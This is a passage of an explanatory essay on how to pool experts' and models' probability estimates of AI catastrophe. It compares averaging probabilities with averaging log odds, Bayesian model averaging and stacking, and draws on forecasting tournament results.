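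Bates's main reply was that any single average hides what matters. Suppose a homeowner believes their house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year, then learns that the risk is 50% if a certain electrician did the wiring and 1% otherwise. Finding out who did the wiring is now valuable. This is a fair point about what to research and a good reason to publish the whole spread of results. But an insurer who couldn't find out who did the wiring would still have to charge for a 10% risk, so the example doesn't support a figure below the arithmetic mean.

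### Averaging the steps or the final answers

Drawing each step's probability from a different person causes a separate problem. Suppose one forecaster gives 90% to each of two steps that a catastrophe requires, and another gives 10% to each. Multiplying each forecaster's two answers gives 81% and 1%, which average to 41%. If an analyst averages each step first, both steps come to 50% and the total is 25%. Drawing each step's answer at random also gives 25% on average, because half the draws combine one forecaster's first answer with the other's second, which gives 9%.

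| | Averaging probabilities | Averaging log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each forecaster's steps, then average | 41% | 17% |
| Average each step, then multiply | 25% | 25% |
| Mix the steps at random, then average (Bates's method) | 25% | 12.5% |

The 41% is right if one of the forecasters understands the whole problem and the other doesn't, and we can't tell which. The first step then has a 50% chance of happening. If it happens, the forecaster who gave it 90% becomes nine times as credible as the one who gave it 10%. The probability of the second step is then 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%, or 82%, and half of 82% is 41%. Averaging the steps first leaves out this change in credibility, which is the same mistake as pooling separate causes of catastrophe and then treating them as independent. The gap between the two methods widens with more steps. With four, averaging final answers gives 33% and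 averaging steps first gives 6%.

Bates conceded that this was the strongest objection to the essay, and found somewhat more correlation between respondents' answers than chance would produce. To see how much it mattered, Bates recalculated with each respondent's six answers kept together. (A few people had skipped questions, so the comparison is slightly rough.)

| | Answers mixed at random | Each person's answers kept together |
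|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 9.7% | 17.3% |
| Averaging log odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

The forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla, also commenting on Schukraft's announcement, said the core problem was the assumption that the steps are independent, and that the choice of average was a lesser problem. Sevilla would have calculated each person's total and then averaged the log odds. On Bates's figures that gives 2.3%, which is close to the original headline estimate. In this survey, the choice of average changes the result by a factor of six or seven, while mixing the answers changes it by a factor of less than two.

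The way Bates asked the question affected the estimate even more. Bates also asked the same people for the overall risk directly, and the geometric mean of their odds was 23.2%, ten times the 2.3% from their multiplied steps. This is probably because a few people gave very low answers to individual steps, and averaging log odds gives tiny products a lot of influence. The headline estimate rose from 1.6% to about 7% when Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, so it's hard to put much trust in it.

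The steps can be correlated as well as the opinions, for example when safeguards share a weakness. Carlsmith's conditional credences allow for this, but simply multiplying failure rates does not. *What are the odds?* (2025) points out that an analyst might then count four layers of protection where there are really only two. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing, the analyst would estimate the risk at 6% when it is actually 25%.

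### A single chain of conditions

Bates varied the numbers but never the form of the model. A search of online forums found eleven models with probabilities, which were Carlsmith's and ten reviewers' versions of it with different numbers. In all eleven, a catastrophe happens only if every step goes badly, so stray low probabilities for individual steps make the overall risk look low.

In a model where survival requires every step to go well, the same stray answers make the risk look high. Suppose the two forecasters from the earlier example judge two safeguards that must both work. One again gives each safeguard a 90% chance of working, and the other gives each 10%. Bates's method puts the chance of survival at 12.5% and the chance of catastrophe at 87.5%. The method can therefore seem to show that risk is very low or very high, depending on whether the analyst chose, before collecting any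 answers, to build the model around the steps needed for catastrophe or for survival.

Bates tried merging some of the six steps, which left the headline estimate largely unchanged, but the shorter model was still a chain of steps. Bates agreed that structural uncertainty needed separate treatment, and in a follow-up essay in 2023 turned the model into a race in which researchers might solve the safety problem before a catastrophe happens. That cut the estimated risk from 9.8% to 6.7%. The 9.8% figure is close to the arithmetic mean of the earlier results and about six times their geometric mean of odds.

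### The forecasting record

Sevilla recommends averaging log odds as the default for combining forecasts, mainly because it has done better in tests. Sevilla gives less weight to Genest's result that only logarithmic pooling treats new evidence consistently, because linear pooling also has attractive properties.

In a 2014 study, Ville Satopää and colleagues pooled the answers of about 1,300 forecasters to 69 questions about world politics. Averaging log odds beat both averaging probabilities and taking the median, and extremizing the result improved it further. A forecaster posting as SimonM then ran a larger test on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The typical question had 78 forecasters.

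SimonM scored the pooled forecasts with the Brier score and the log score, both of which are lower for better forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

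| Rule and weights | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities, equal weights | 0.138 | 0.438 |
| Median, equal weights | 0.134 | 0.417 |
| Averaging log odds, equal weights | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Averaging probabilities, more weight on recent forecasts | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median, more weight on recent forecasts | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Averaging log odds, more weight on recent forecasts | 0.116 | 0.370 |

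Averaging log odds scored better than averaging probabilities, whether forecasts were weighted equally or by recency, but the choice of weights mattered more. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the Brier score of averaging probabilities by 0.016, twice as much as switching to log odds did with equal weights. Metaculus's own prediction, which also takes account of forecasters' track records, scored better still, at 0.110, though on only 722 of the questions.

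Part of the advantage of averaging log odds may come from the forecasters' habits. It usually gives a more extreme answer than averaging probabilities, which helps if forecasters are too cautious. By Metaculus's own measure, its forecasters were 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% afterwards. On 330 more recent questions, the gap in Brier scores between the two rules was 0.004, down from 0.006. The forecasters also tended to overestimate how likely the events in the questions were, which favours any rule that gives lower figures for unlikely events.

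Sevilla tried to separate the effect of averaging log odds from that of extremizing by giving each rule the extremizing factor that suited it best. The Brier scores were then identical, but averaging log odds still had a better log score. This suggests that averaging log odds has a real advantage, mainly when extreme forecasts are involved. The evidence is weak, though, because Sevilla chose the factors after seeing the outcomes. When SimonM instead extremized log odds by the factor that had worked best on the previous 100 questions, the result was about the same as without extremizing.

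These tests provide little evidence about very rare events. SimonM's data recorded forecasts in whole percentage points from 1% to 99%, so it could not have included a forecast as low as the track-record model's 0.5%. If all 847 questions had concerned events with a true chance of one in 1,000, fewer than one would be expected to happen, and a single surprise could have changed the ranking. In a 1978 experiment, David Seaver had 11 groups of four people answer 100 trivia questions and found little difference between the rules, but the probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, where the rules nearly agree. The 2026 test of language models on Colombian law used multiple-choice questions and majority votes, so it doesn't show how the rules perform on rare events either. The evidence for averaging log odds comes from ordinary forecasting questions, and applying it to AI catastrophe is a large extrapolation.

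### When the average decides a choice

Toby Ord, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on aliens, is among those who think the default averaging method should depend on what the estimate is for. In one of his examples, someone can take a guaranteed 10 or a gamble that might pay 500. One expert puts the chance of winning at 10%, and another puts it at 0.1%.

| | Pooled chance of winning | Value of the gamble | Better choice |
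|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probabilities | 5.05% | 25.3 | The gamble |
| Averaging log odds | 1.04% | 5.2 | The sure 10 |

Ord thinks the gamble is the better choice. Suppose the second expert had said one in a billion instead. Averaging probabilities still gives 5%, but averaging log odds gives about one in 100,000. At that probability, the gamble would look worse than the sure 10 even if the prize were 500,000. It seems wrong to reject such a prize when one of two equally trusted experts gives it a 10% chance. Preventing an AI catastrophe similarly offers a large benefit that depends on a disputed probability.

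Some forecasters replied that nobody competent says "one in a billion" without overwhelming evidence, so such a number should have a large effect. Ord answered that scientists often build a model, calculate a probability of one in a trillion, and report that figure without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. This worry applies especially to AI risk, where analysts often pool the outputs of models directly.

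Sevilla uses an example to defend the sensitivity of log-odds averaging to extreme forecasts. An outsider gives an event a 10% probability, and an insider with private information gives it either 0.1% or 0.01%. Averaging the probabilities gives about 5% in both cases, which loses most of the insider's information. Averaging the log odds gives 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second.

But the more extreme forecast doesn't always come from the person who knows more. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts forecasting the exact sequence of 20 coin tosses. One treats every sequence as equally likely, which gives each about one chance in a million. The other gives 10% to one particular sequence. Giving 10% requires special knowledge, whereas anyone who knew nothing about the coin would say one in a million. A very low estimate of AI risk could likewise reflect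 detailed knowledge of why catastrophe won't happen, or only the general fact that most predicted disasters don't happen.

Ord also shows that the order of calculation can matter more than the choice of average. Suppose two experts put an institution's annual chance of collapse at 10% and 0.1%. Averaging these gives 5.05% a year and an expected life of about 20 years, while averaging log odds gives roughly 100 years. But the experts' figures imply expected lives of 10 and 1,000 years, which average to 505. Pooling the annual risk first goes wrong for the same reason as pooling the steps first. Each year the institution survives is evidence for the expert who gave the lower figure, so the pooled rate should fall over time rather than stay fixed. An analyst with several annual estimates of AI risk should therefore calculate the total risk over the whole period under each estimate before averaging.

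### Rival hypotheses and several judges

Two examples from the comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds* show why the choice of rule can't rest on the numbers alone. In the first, nine people say that a lottery ticket has one chance in 100 million of winning, and a tenth, who is badly wrong, says one in 10. Averaging the probabilities gives about 1%, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. In the second, ten people give the same estimates for the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine consider only the length of the sequence, but the tenth is right, having looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19.

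If each estimate assumes a different account of how the world works, and one of the accounts is roughly correct, the analyst should average probabilities. Sevilla agrees, and explicitly exempts models with mutually exclusive assumptions from the log-odds default. The three-model example fits this exception best. If the many-safeguards model is right, the risk is 40%, and the track-record model's low figure does not reduce it. With equal weights, and if one of the three models is roughly right, the combined estimate is 15.2% rather than 5.3%.

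Averaging log odds makes more sense when judges have considered all the hypotheses and differ in how they read the evidence. One commenter simulated experts who watch the same evidence build up but stop at different, unknown times. Those who stop later have seen more evidence, so they tend to give more extreme forecasts. Averaging log odds gives those forecasts more influence, and it beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings.

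Bates's 1.6% doesn't fit either case. If the 5,000 products are possible worlds, the right summary is their arithmetic mean, 9.7%. If they represent the opinions of 42 judges, each judge's answers should stay together, which gives 2.3% from the separate steps or 23.2% from the direct question. Just over half of the products were below 3%, but if they represent opinions, they mostly combine answers from different judges, so this finding can't show that we probably live in a low-risk world.

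An analyst can use both rules by having each judge average probabilities over the rival models and then averaging the judges' log odds. The choice of rule for combining the judges' estimates often makes little difference, because judges who have taken every model seriously tend to differ less than the models do. If three judges arrive at 5%, 10% and 20%, averaging log odds gives 10.2% and averaging probabilities gives 11.7%.

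## Bayesian model averaging: weights from the evidence

Averaging the probabilities from rival models requires deciding how much weight to give each one. Bayesian model averaging sets the weights from the evidence, so a model gains weight when it assigned a higher probability than its rivals did to what happened.

The analyst first gives each model a prior weight, which is the probability that the model is true before the evidence comes in. The evidence then changes the weights in the same way as in Raiffa's theorem:

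new weight = (prior weight × probability the model gave the observation) / (sum of these products over all models)

The last step is an ordinary linear pool with the new weights.

In the three-model example, the observation could be a serious but contained accident at an AI company. Each model starts with a weight of one third.

| Model | Probability it gave the accident | New weight | Risk of catastrophe | Weight × risk |
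|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step | 30% | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Many-safeguards | 60% | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| Track-record | 10% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

The combined risk is 25.6%, up from 15.2% with equal weights. The new weights match the second column only because the prior weights are equal and the three probabilities add up to 100%. Accident probabilities of 3%, 6% and 1% would give the same new weights, because only the ratios matter. A model can therefore receive most of the weight even if it assigned the observation a very low probability.

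The calculation also assumes that the accident leaves each model's estimate unchanged. That holds if, under each model, the accident is equally likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming. The monitoring incident used earlier to compare the pooling rules didn't meet this condition, so the analyst had to revise the three estimates as well as the weights.

The prior weights have to come from a source other than the evidence. According to Nold, Meinfelder and Kaplan (2024), in *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking*, analysts usually start by treating every model as equally likely to be true, and most software does so by default. That assumption affects the estimate here. An analyst who starts with 20% on the step-by-step model, 10% on the many-safeguards model and 70% on the track-record model begins with a risk of 5.4%, and the same accident raises it to 14.4%,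 compared with 25.6% under equal weights.

The weights also depend, less visibly, on the priors inside each model. Most statistical models contain unknown quantities, and the probability that such a model gives to an observation is an average over their possible values, weighted by how plausible each value seemed in advance. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) describe a quantity that probably lies between −1 and 1, for which the analyst chose a bell-shaped prior with a scale of 10. Changing the scale to 100 barely affects the estimate of the quantity, because both priors are nearly flat between −1 and 1. But it spreads the prior over a range ten times as wide, which divides the probability the model gives to the data by roughly ten. If the model and a single rival had previously had equal weights, the model's weight would drop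 from 50% to 9%. The ranges that people put on the inputs of AI risk models are mostly guesses, so the weights could depend heavily on how wide those ranges are.

### Reweighting forecasts of AGI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, applied the method to when AGI will arrive, not whether it will cause a catastrophe. Davidson asked what someone should have believed if, since 1956, they had learned only how much effort was going into AI research and that nobody had yet built AGI. The simplest version treats each year as an attempt with a constant but unknown chance of success. In Davidson's main setting, if the estimated chance for the first year is 1 in N, then after n failed years the estimate for the next year is 1 in N + n. Starting from 1 in 100, the 64 failed years to 2020 lower it to 1 in 164.

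The first-year chance matters most and is very hard to pin down. Davidson therefore put weight on several values and adjusted the weights according to how well each one had predicted the absence of AGI. In one calculation, three values start with equal weight. (The second column follows from Davidson's formula.)

| Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Weight in 1956 | Weight in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 |
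|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 12% | 33% | 7.4% | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | 61% | 33% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 33% | 56% | 1.5% |

The combined probability of AGI by 2036 is 9.5% with the weights fixed at one third and 5.4% with the updated weights. The calculation uses the 64 failures twice, once to lower each rule's forecast and once to shift the weights between rules. This isn't double counting, because the first step revises the annual chance of AGI assuming a given rule is right, and the second revises how likely each rule is to be right.

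Davidson at first thought that updating the weights was optional, but dropped that view after working through an example. Suppose that on one theory, each press of a button has a 50% chance of making a sound, and on the other, the button never makes a sound. Someone who gives each theory 50% must think there is at least a 50% chance of never hearing anything. But if they keep the weights fixed, they give each press a 25% chance of making a sound, so the chance of three silent presses is 0.75³, or 42%, which contradicts the 50% minimum. With updating, the weight on the first theory falls to a third after one silent press and a fifth after two, and the chance of three silent presses is 56%, which is consistent with that minimum.

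The absence of AGI counts only against rules that made AGI likely by now. In another of Davidson's calculations, a rule based on calendar years, with a first-year chance of 1 in 300, and a faster rule start with equal weight. The faster rule counts an attempt each time the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system grows by 1%. By 2020 its weight has fallen from 50% to 23%, and the combined forecast for 2036 drops from 13% to 8.3%. If the faster rule instead starts counting only once AI developers use as much computation as a human brain does in two weeks, its weight rises slightly, to 55%. Under that version, serious attempts had barely begun by 2020, so the decades without AGI are little evidence against it. Anyone can therefore protect an aggressive forecast from the historical record by arguing, perhaps correctly, that the real attempts started recently.

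Davidson chose the initial weights by intuition and reached an overall estimate of 8% for 2036, though other plausible inputs gave anything from 1% to 18%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The framework deliberately ignored what AI systems could do, which Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) listed among its main weaknesses. Davidson calculated that the 8% would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025, partly because fewer years would remain. Because the framework only counts years without AGI, it treats 2025 as one more failure, even though AI systems reached gold-medal standard that July at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

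### Too little evidence about catastrophe

Davidson could reweight the rules because each one implied a definite probability that AGI would not have arrived by now. Few models of AI catastrophe assign a probability to anything people can already observe. Carlsmith's six credences, for instance, concern the world by 2070, and it isn't obvious what probability they imply for an accident in 2026. An analyst can fill in the missing prediction, but doing so after the accident gives them a lot of freedom. If they decide that the many-safeguards model assigned the accident a probability of 30% instead of 60%, the combined risk falls from 25.6% to 19.4%.

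All of the models give a probability that the catastrophe would have happened by now, but its absence so far is only weak evidence for or against any of them. If each of the three models spreads its risk evenly over the 25 years before its deadline, five years without a catastrophe have a probability of 99% under the step-by-step model, 92% under the many-safeguards model and 99.9% under the track-record model. Those five years lower the many-safeguards model's weight only from 33.3% to 31.6%, even though it puts the total risk at 40%.

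Indirect evidence might do better, if people who disagree about the risk also disagree about a question that will be settled soon. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagree about how abruptly AI will become powerful, tried to find such a question. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano gave an AI gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 a probability of 8%, against Yudkowsky's 16%. He calculated that if they started with equal weight, a gold medal should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight, and no gold medal should give Christiano about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's. The question resolved in Yudkowsky's favour in 2025. It would take about seven independent results like that to move from even odds to 100 to 1.

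Even the doubling is probably too much. Christiano stopped recommending it after a commenter objected, because neither forecaster had thought carefully about the olympiad, and the bet compared a few hours of each person's thinking rather than their theories of AI. Christiano had also listed deeper disagreements that the bet didn't test, such as whether progress is continuous in fields where many people compete. The two forecasters had looked for other clean disagreements that would be settled in time and found none.

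The 2022 forecasting tournament asked far more questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that the two groups of participants assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
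| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If each group is treated as a model and both start with equal weight, the olympiad result alone gives the experts 79% of the weight. Pooling the two groups' median probabilities that a tenth of humanity will die by 2100 (12% and 2.13%) would then give 9.9%, up from 7.1% with equal weights. The four results aren't independent, so it would be a mistake to multiply them all together, which would give the experts more than 98% of the weight. Someone who underestimates language models on one mathematics test will probably underestimate them on the next.

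A more serious problem with using these results is that participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk. The experts were less surprised by AI progress, but a person can expect rapid progress and still think that society will keep it under control. The probabilities in the table are evidence about whether to expect rapid progress, but they provide almost no evidence about whether society will control it.

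*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a more direct attempt to find informative evidence. It brought together a concerned group, which gave an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 20%, and a sceptical group, which gave it 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by about one point. If good questions can do no more than that, then for the next several years an average of the two views will mostly reflect their initial weights.

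### When every model on the list is wrong

Bayesian model averaging compares the models only with one another, so a model can gain weight merely because its rivals are poor. In Davidson's framework, for example, an analyst who starts with 20% on AGI being impossible and 80% on the rule with a first-year chance of 1 in 10 would have 67% on "impossible" by 2020. Davidson thought this implausible and took it as a reason to avoid such high first-year chances. If the analyst had split the 80% equally between that rule and the one with a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000, the weight on "impossible" would be only 32%. The evidence is the same in both cases, but in the first, "impossible" was the only model that predicted a long wait.

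More evidence would solve this problem if the true model were on the list, because its weight would approach 100%. On an open or complete list, the weight instead concentrates on the model closest to the truth, even if that model is badly wrong. Suppose two models start with equal weight and forecast a long series of questions, 40% of which resolve yes. One model gives every question a 20% chance of resolving yes, and the other gives each 60%.

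| Questions resolved | Weight on the 20% model | Weight on the 60% model | Averaged forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 10 | 44% | 56% | 42.3% |
| 100 | 9% | 91% | 56.5% |
| 1,000 | almost 0% | almost 100% | 60% |

Both models are off by 20 percentage points, yet after 1,000 questions the odds in favour of the second are about 17 billion to one. The averaged forecast was exactly right before any evidence came in and gets steadily worse. (Stacking would keep the weights equal here.)

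The second model wins because of how Bayes' rule scores forecasts. Each "yes" triples its odds against the first model, since 60% is three times 20%. Each "no" halves them, since the second model gave "no" 40% and the first gave it 80%. Ten questions with four yeses and six noes therefore multiply the odds by 3⁴ / 2⁶, or 81/64, and the odds keep growing if later questions follow the same pattern. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures a model's distance from the truth as the average amount by which its log score is worse than that of a forecaster who knows the true rate. Here it is 0.105 for the first model and 0.081 for the second, although the two tie on the Brier score.

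Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a general version of this result in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) presents the result for a finite list of models as a strong guarantee, because the method reliably finds the best model available. That is fair if the aim is to pick one model. But a regulator would be badly misled if they read a weight of nearly 100% as near-certainty that the model is true. In this example, a regulator who only wanted a good forecast would also be badly misled.

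When two models are exactly equally wrong, chance decides which one gets the weight. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, consider a fair coin and two models, one giving heads a 40% chance and the other 60%. The odds between the models depend only on the difference between the number of heads and tails. If 1,000 tosses give 506 heads, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the second model gets more than 99% of the weight. One of the two models gets more than 99% in about 73% of series of 1,000 tosses, and almost certainly does in a million tosses.

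A slightly better model may not get more weight at first. If the first model gives heads a 42% chance, it is closer to the truth and will eventually get almost all the weight. Yet in about 15% of series of 1,000 tosses, the worse model gets over 99% of it. Yang and Zhu study evolutionary trees. Biologists routinely report probabilities of 100% for groupings of species, and sometimes get conflicting trees from the same data.

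Economists have run into the same trouble. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) re-examined an influential comparison of nine versions of a model of the economy, in which one version had received 99% of the weight. They resampled the data 1,000 times to imitate chance variation. In 35% of the resamples, a single version got more than 99% of the weight, but the winner varied among five versions. The economists who made the original comparison seem not to have trusted the result either, since they carried on with a version that had received 1%.

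Nold and colleagues are less concerned, writing that the best model's weight is often well below 100% in practice. Both observations can be true. Oelrich and colleagues show mathematically, for a simple class of models, that overconfidence is less likely when the models overlap heavily, as regressions that share most of their variables do. It is more likely when the models approximate reality in very different ways, are very flexible, or understate how much the data vary. The published models of AI risk are a short list of very different models, which makes them especially prone to it. If enough evidence ever emerged to move their weights substantially, the weight could shift to one model for poor reasons.

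### The case for the method

Bayesian model averaging is optimal if the list of models and the priors are right. Yao and colleagues, who recommend stacking for open lists, accept this. Imagine 6,000 worlds, with 2,000 matching each of the three fictional models. The accident happens in 600 of the step-by-step worlds, 1,200 of the many-safeguards worlds and 200 of the track-record worlds. Catastrophe follows in 30, 480 and 1 of these respectively, which is 511 of the 2,000 worlds with an accident, or 25.6%. Someone who knows only that the accident has happened can't give a better estimate than that, whatever combining rule they use. A critic has to dispute the list, the priors or the models' probabilities for the accident.

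Defenders can also try to repair the list. Both Yao and colleagues and Oelrich and colleagues prefer to build one larger model that contains the rivals as special cases. For the five safeguards described earlier, the larger model could treat the number of failures needed for catastrophe as unknown, anywhere from one to five, instead of allowing only one or five. This takes more work, and it isn't clear what single model would contain both a causal chain and a track record.

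Another fix keeps the same models but makes their weights more stable. A comment on *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024), a blog post with the same title as the paper, recommends BayesBag, which calculates the weights on many resamples of the data and averages them. With 506 heads in 1,000 tosses, this would give the second coin model a much more sensible weight of about 65%, instead of over 99%. But BayesBag needs a reasonable amount of data to resample, so it is little help in estimating the risk of AI catastrophe.

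The simplest fix is to add a catch-all entry for every model nobody has written down. In the series of questions where 40% resolve yes, an analyst could give 10% of the initial weight to an entry that treats every possible rate of yes answers as equally likely, and split the rest between the other two models. The catch-all's weight is 9% after 10 questions, but about 99% after 100, when the evidence has shown that both original models were wrong and the averaged forecast is close to 40%. This works because there are 100 resolved questions of the same kind and every possible rate is easy to list. For AI catastrophe, the analyst would have to decide what unknown models predict and would have hardly any outcomes to correct a bad guess, so the catch-all would keep roughly its initial weight.

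## Stacking: weights from forecasting accuracy

Stacking chooses the weights that would have made the combined forecast most accurate on known outcomes. It can work even if none of the models is true, but it needs outcomes to check their forecasts against, which is a serious problem when forecasting AI catastrophe.

In the version that Yao and colleagues recommend, the analyst removes one outcome from the data, fits each model to the rest, and records the probability that each model gives to the missing outcome. After doing this for every outcome in turn, the analyst looks for the weights that maximise

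average of log(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability the first model gave to an outcome when fitted without that outcome, and the average is over all outcomes. The weights can't be negative and must sum to one.

The logarithm in this formula is the log score, without the minus sign it had in the comparison of Metaculus forecasts. With the minus sign, lower is better: a forecast that gave 90% to what happened scores 0.11, one that gave 50% scores 0.69, and one that gave 1% scores 4.61. The log score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

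Leaving out each outcome in turn prevents a model from gaining weight by memorising the data. A model that stored every past answer and gave each one a probability of 99% would outscore any model that actually forecasts on those answers, and would get all the weight. When an answer is left out, the model has nothing to look up and can only assign a probability of 50%.

The two models that gave every question the same chance of resolving yes, 20% in one and 60% in the other, illustrate how stacking sets weights. Neither has parameters to fit, so leaving outcomes out doesn't change their predictions. If 40% of a long series of questions resolve yes, mixtures of the two models score as follows.

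| Weight on the 20% model | Weight on the 60% model | Combined forecast | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% | 0.778 |
| 75% | 25% | 30% | 0.696 |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 0.673 |
| 25% | 75% | 50% | 0.693 |
| 0% | 100% | 60% | 0.754 |

Stacking gives each model half the weight. The combined forecast is 40%, which is calibrated because 40% of the questions resolve yes. Bayesian model averaging put nearly all the weight on the 60% model because it scores each model separately, and the 60% model does slightly better on its own. Stacking scores the combined forecast, so a model can gain weight by correcting another model's errors.

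Stacking also limits the influence of near-duplicate models. If an analyst adds eight copies of the 60% model, equal weights raise the combined forecast from 40% to 56%. Stacking leaves it at 40%, because the nine identical models share the half of the weight that the single model had. In a simulation with 15 data points, Yao and colleagues likewise found that adding copies of one model made the Bayesian average worse but barely changed the stacked forecast. With enough outcomes, an analyst could use stacking to decide how much weight to give a group of similar language models.

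Standard stacking weights cannot move the forecast outside the range of the models' forecasts. If 70% of the questions resolved yes, the best mixture would put all the weight on the 60% model. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, allow negative weights, which can improve predictions of quantities such as prices but can also produce impossible probabilities. Weights of 1.25 on the 60% model and −0.25 on the 20% model would give the correct 70%, but on a question where the first model said 10% and the second 90%, the same weights would give −10%.

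### What replaces a closed list

Stacking assumes that future questions will resemble the ones used for scoring, whereas Bayesian model averaging assumes that the true model is on the list. If the next questions come from a field where only 10% resolve yes, the half-and-half mixture will still give 40%, and the earlier questions would have given the analyst no sign of the problem.

Le and Clarke prove that, as independent outcomes accumulate, the average error on left-out outcomes approaches the error the analyst should expect on the next one. The proof covers complete lists, where a true model exists but nobody can use it. They have no such proof for open lists, because they think it is wrong to assume that a true model exists there. The case for stacking on open lists rests instead on its good results in practice. The list of AI risk models looks open, so stacking them has this weaker justification.

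A stacking weight of 50% means that the model makes up half of the combined forecast, not that it has a 50% chance of being true.

Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, tried stacking on statistical models written by a language model. The three forecasting tasks, described in words, were to predict US counties' expected annual losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. For each task, the language model wrote 250 candidate models as computer programs, and the researchers kept those that ran. They fitted the models to 20 counties and tested the combined forecasts on 10 others. Their version of stacking penalized moving away from the Bayesian weights. In the results, a score closer to zero is better.

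| Task | Largest Bayesian weight | Largest stacking weights | Bayesian score | Stacking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 100% | 75.9%, 23.8%, 0.3% | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 100% | 58.8%, 41.2% | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 99.8% | 66.6%, 33.4% | −177.922 | −177.897 |

In the hurricane task, stacking gave practically no weight to the model that had received all of the Bayesian weight, yet the two methods' forecasts were almost equally accurate. Ten test counties are too few to reveal a small difference. The experiment shows that stacking avoids putting all the weight on one model, but it gives no reason to think that stacking forecasts better here. Bhide and colleagues also caution that the weights may not reflect the real uncertainty, because the mixture depends on how good and how varied the candidates are. A language model could write 250 models of AI risk just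 as easily, but there would be no data comparable to the 20 counties to fit them to.

### No catastrophes to train on

Stacking works badly here because the only outcome observed so far is that no AI catastrophe has happened. Suppose the analyst scores each model on its forecast of whether a catastrophe would occur in each past year. None occurred, so the model that gives catastrophe the lowest probability scores best every time, and mixing in any other model makes the score worse. In the three-model example, the track-record model gets all the weight after a single year, and the combined estimate is 0.5%. If someone added a model that gave catastrophe zero probability, that model would get all the weight instead.

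Bayesian model averaging changes the weights much less than stacking does with the same data. Five years without a catastrophe lowered the many-safeguards model's weight by less than two percentage points, because under that model, too, most years pass without one.

The usual remedy is to score forecasters on other questions. In the Classical Model, experts answer calibration questions as well as the questions of interest. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* describes the calibration questions as closely related to the questions of interest, but with answers that the researchers know or will learn during the study. Experts whose stated ranges fit the known answers get more weight. Unlike stacking, the method scores each expert separately, but it also assumes that accuracy carries over from one set of questions to the other.

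Some evidence supports that assumption. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, which defends the use of the Classical Model to forecast sea-level rise, points to a test on 62 studies. The testers set the weights using some of each study's calibration questions and checked them on the rest. This shows whether accuracy carries over between calibration questions, but the questions of real interest could still differ from those, and for AI catastrophe the difference could be very large.

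### The tournament's near-term questions

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers the best test so far. Its 169 participants (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 38 of the questions had known answers by mid-2025. These covered AI progress, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons.

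Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, while a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual participants didn't beat either rule, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

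Experts had given each of the four AI benchmark results a higher probability than superforecasters had (24.6% against 9.7% on average). Giving superforecasters any weight would have worsened the combined score, so stacking on these questions would give experts all the weight. Superforecasters were closer on two climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable energy cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

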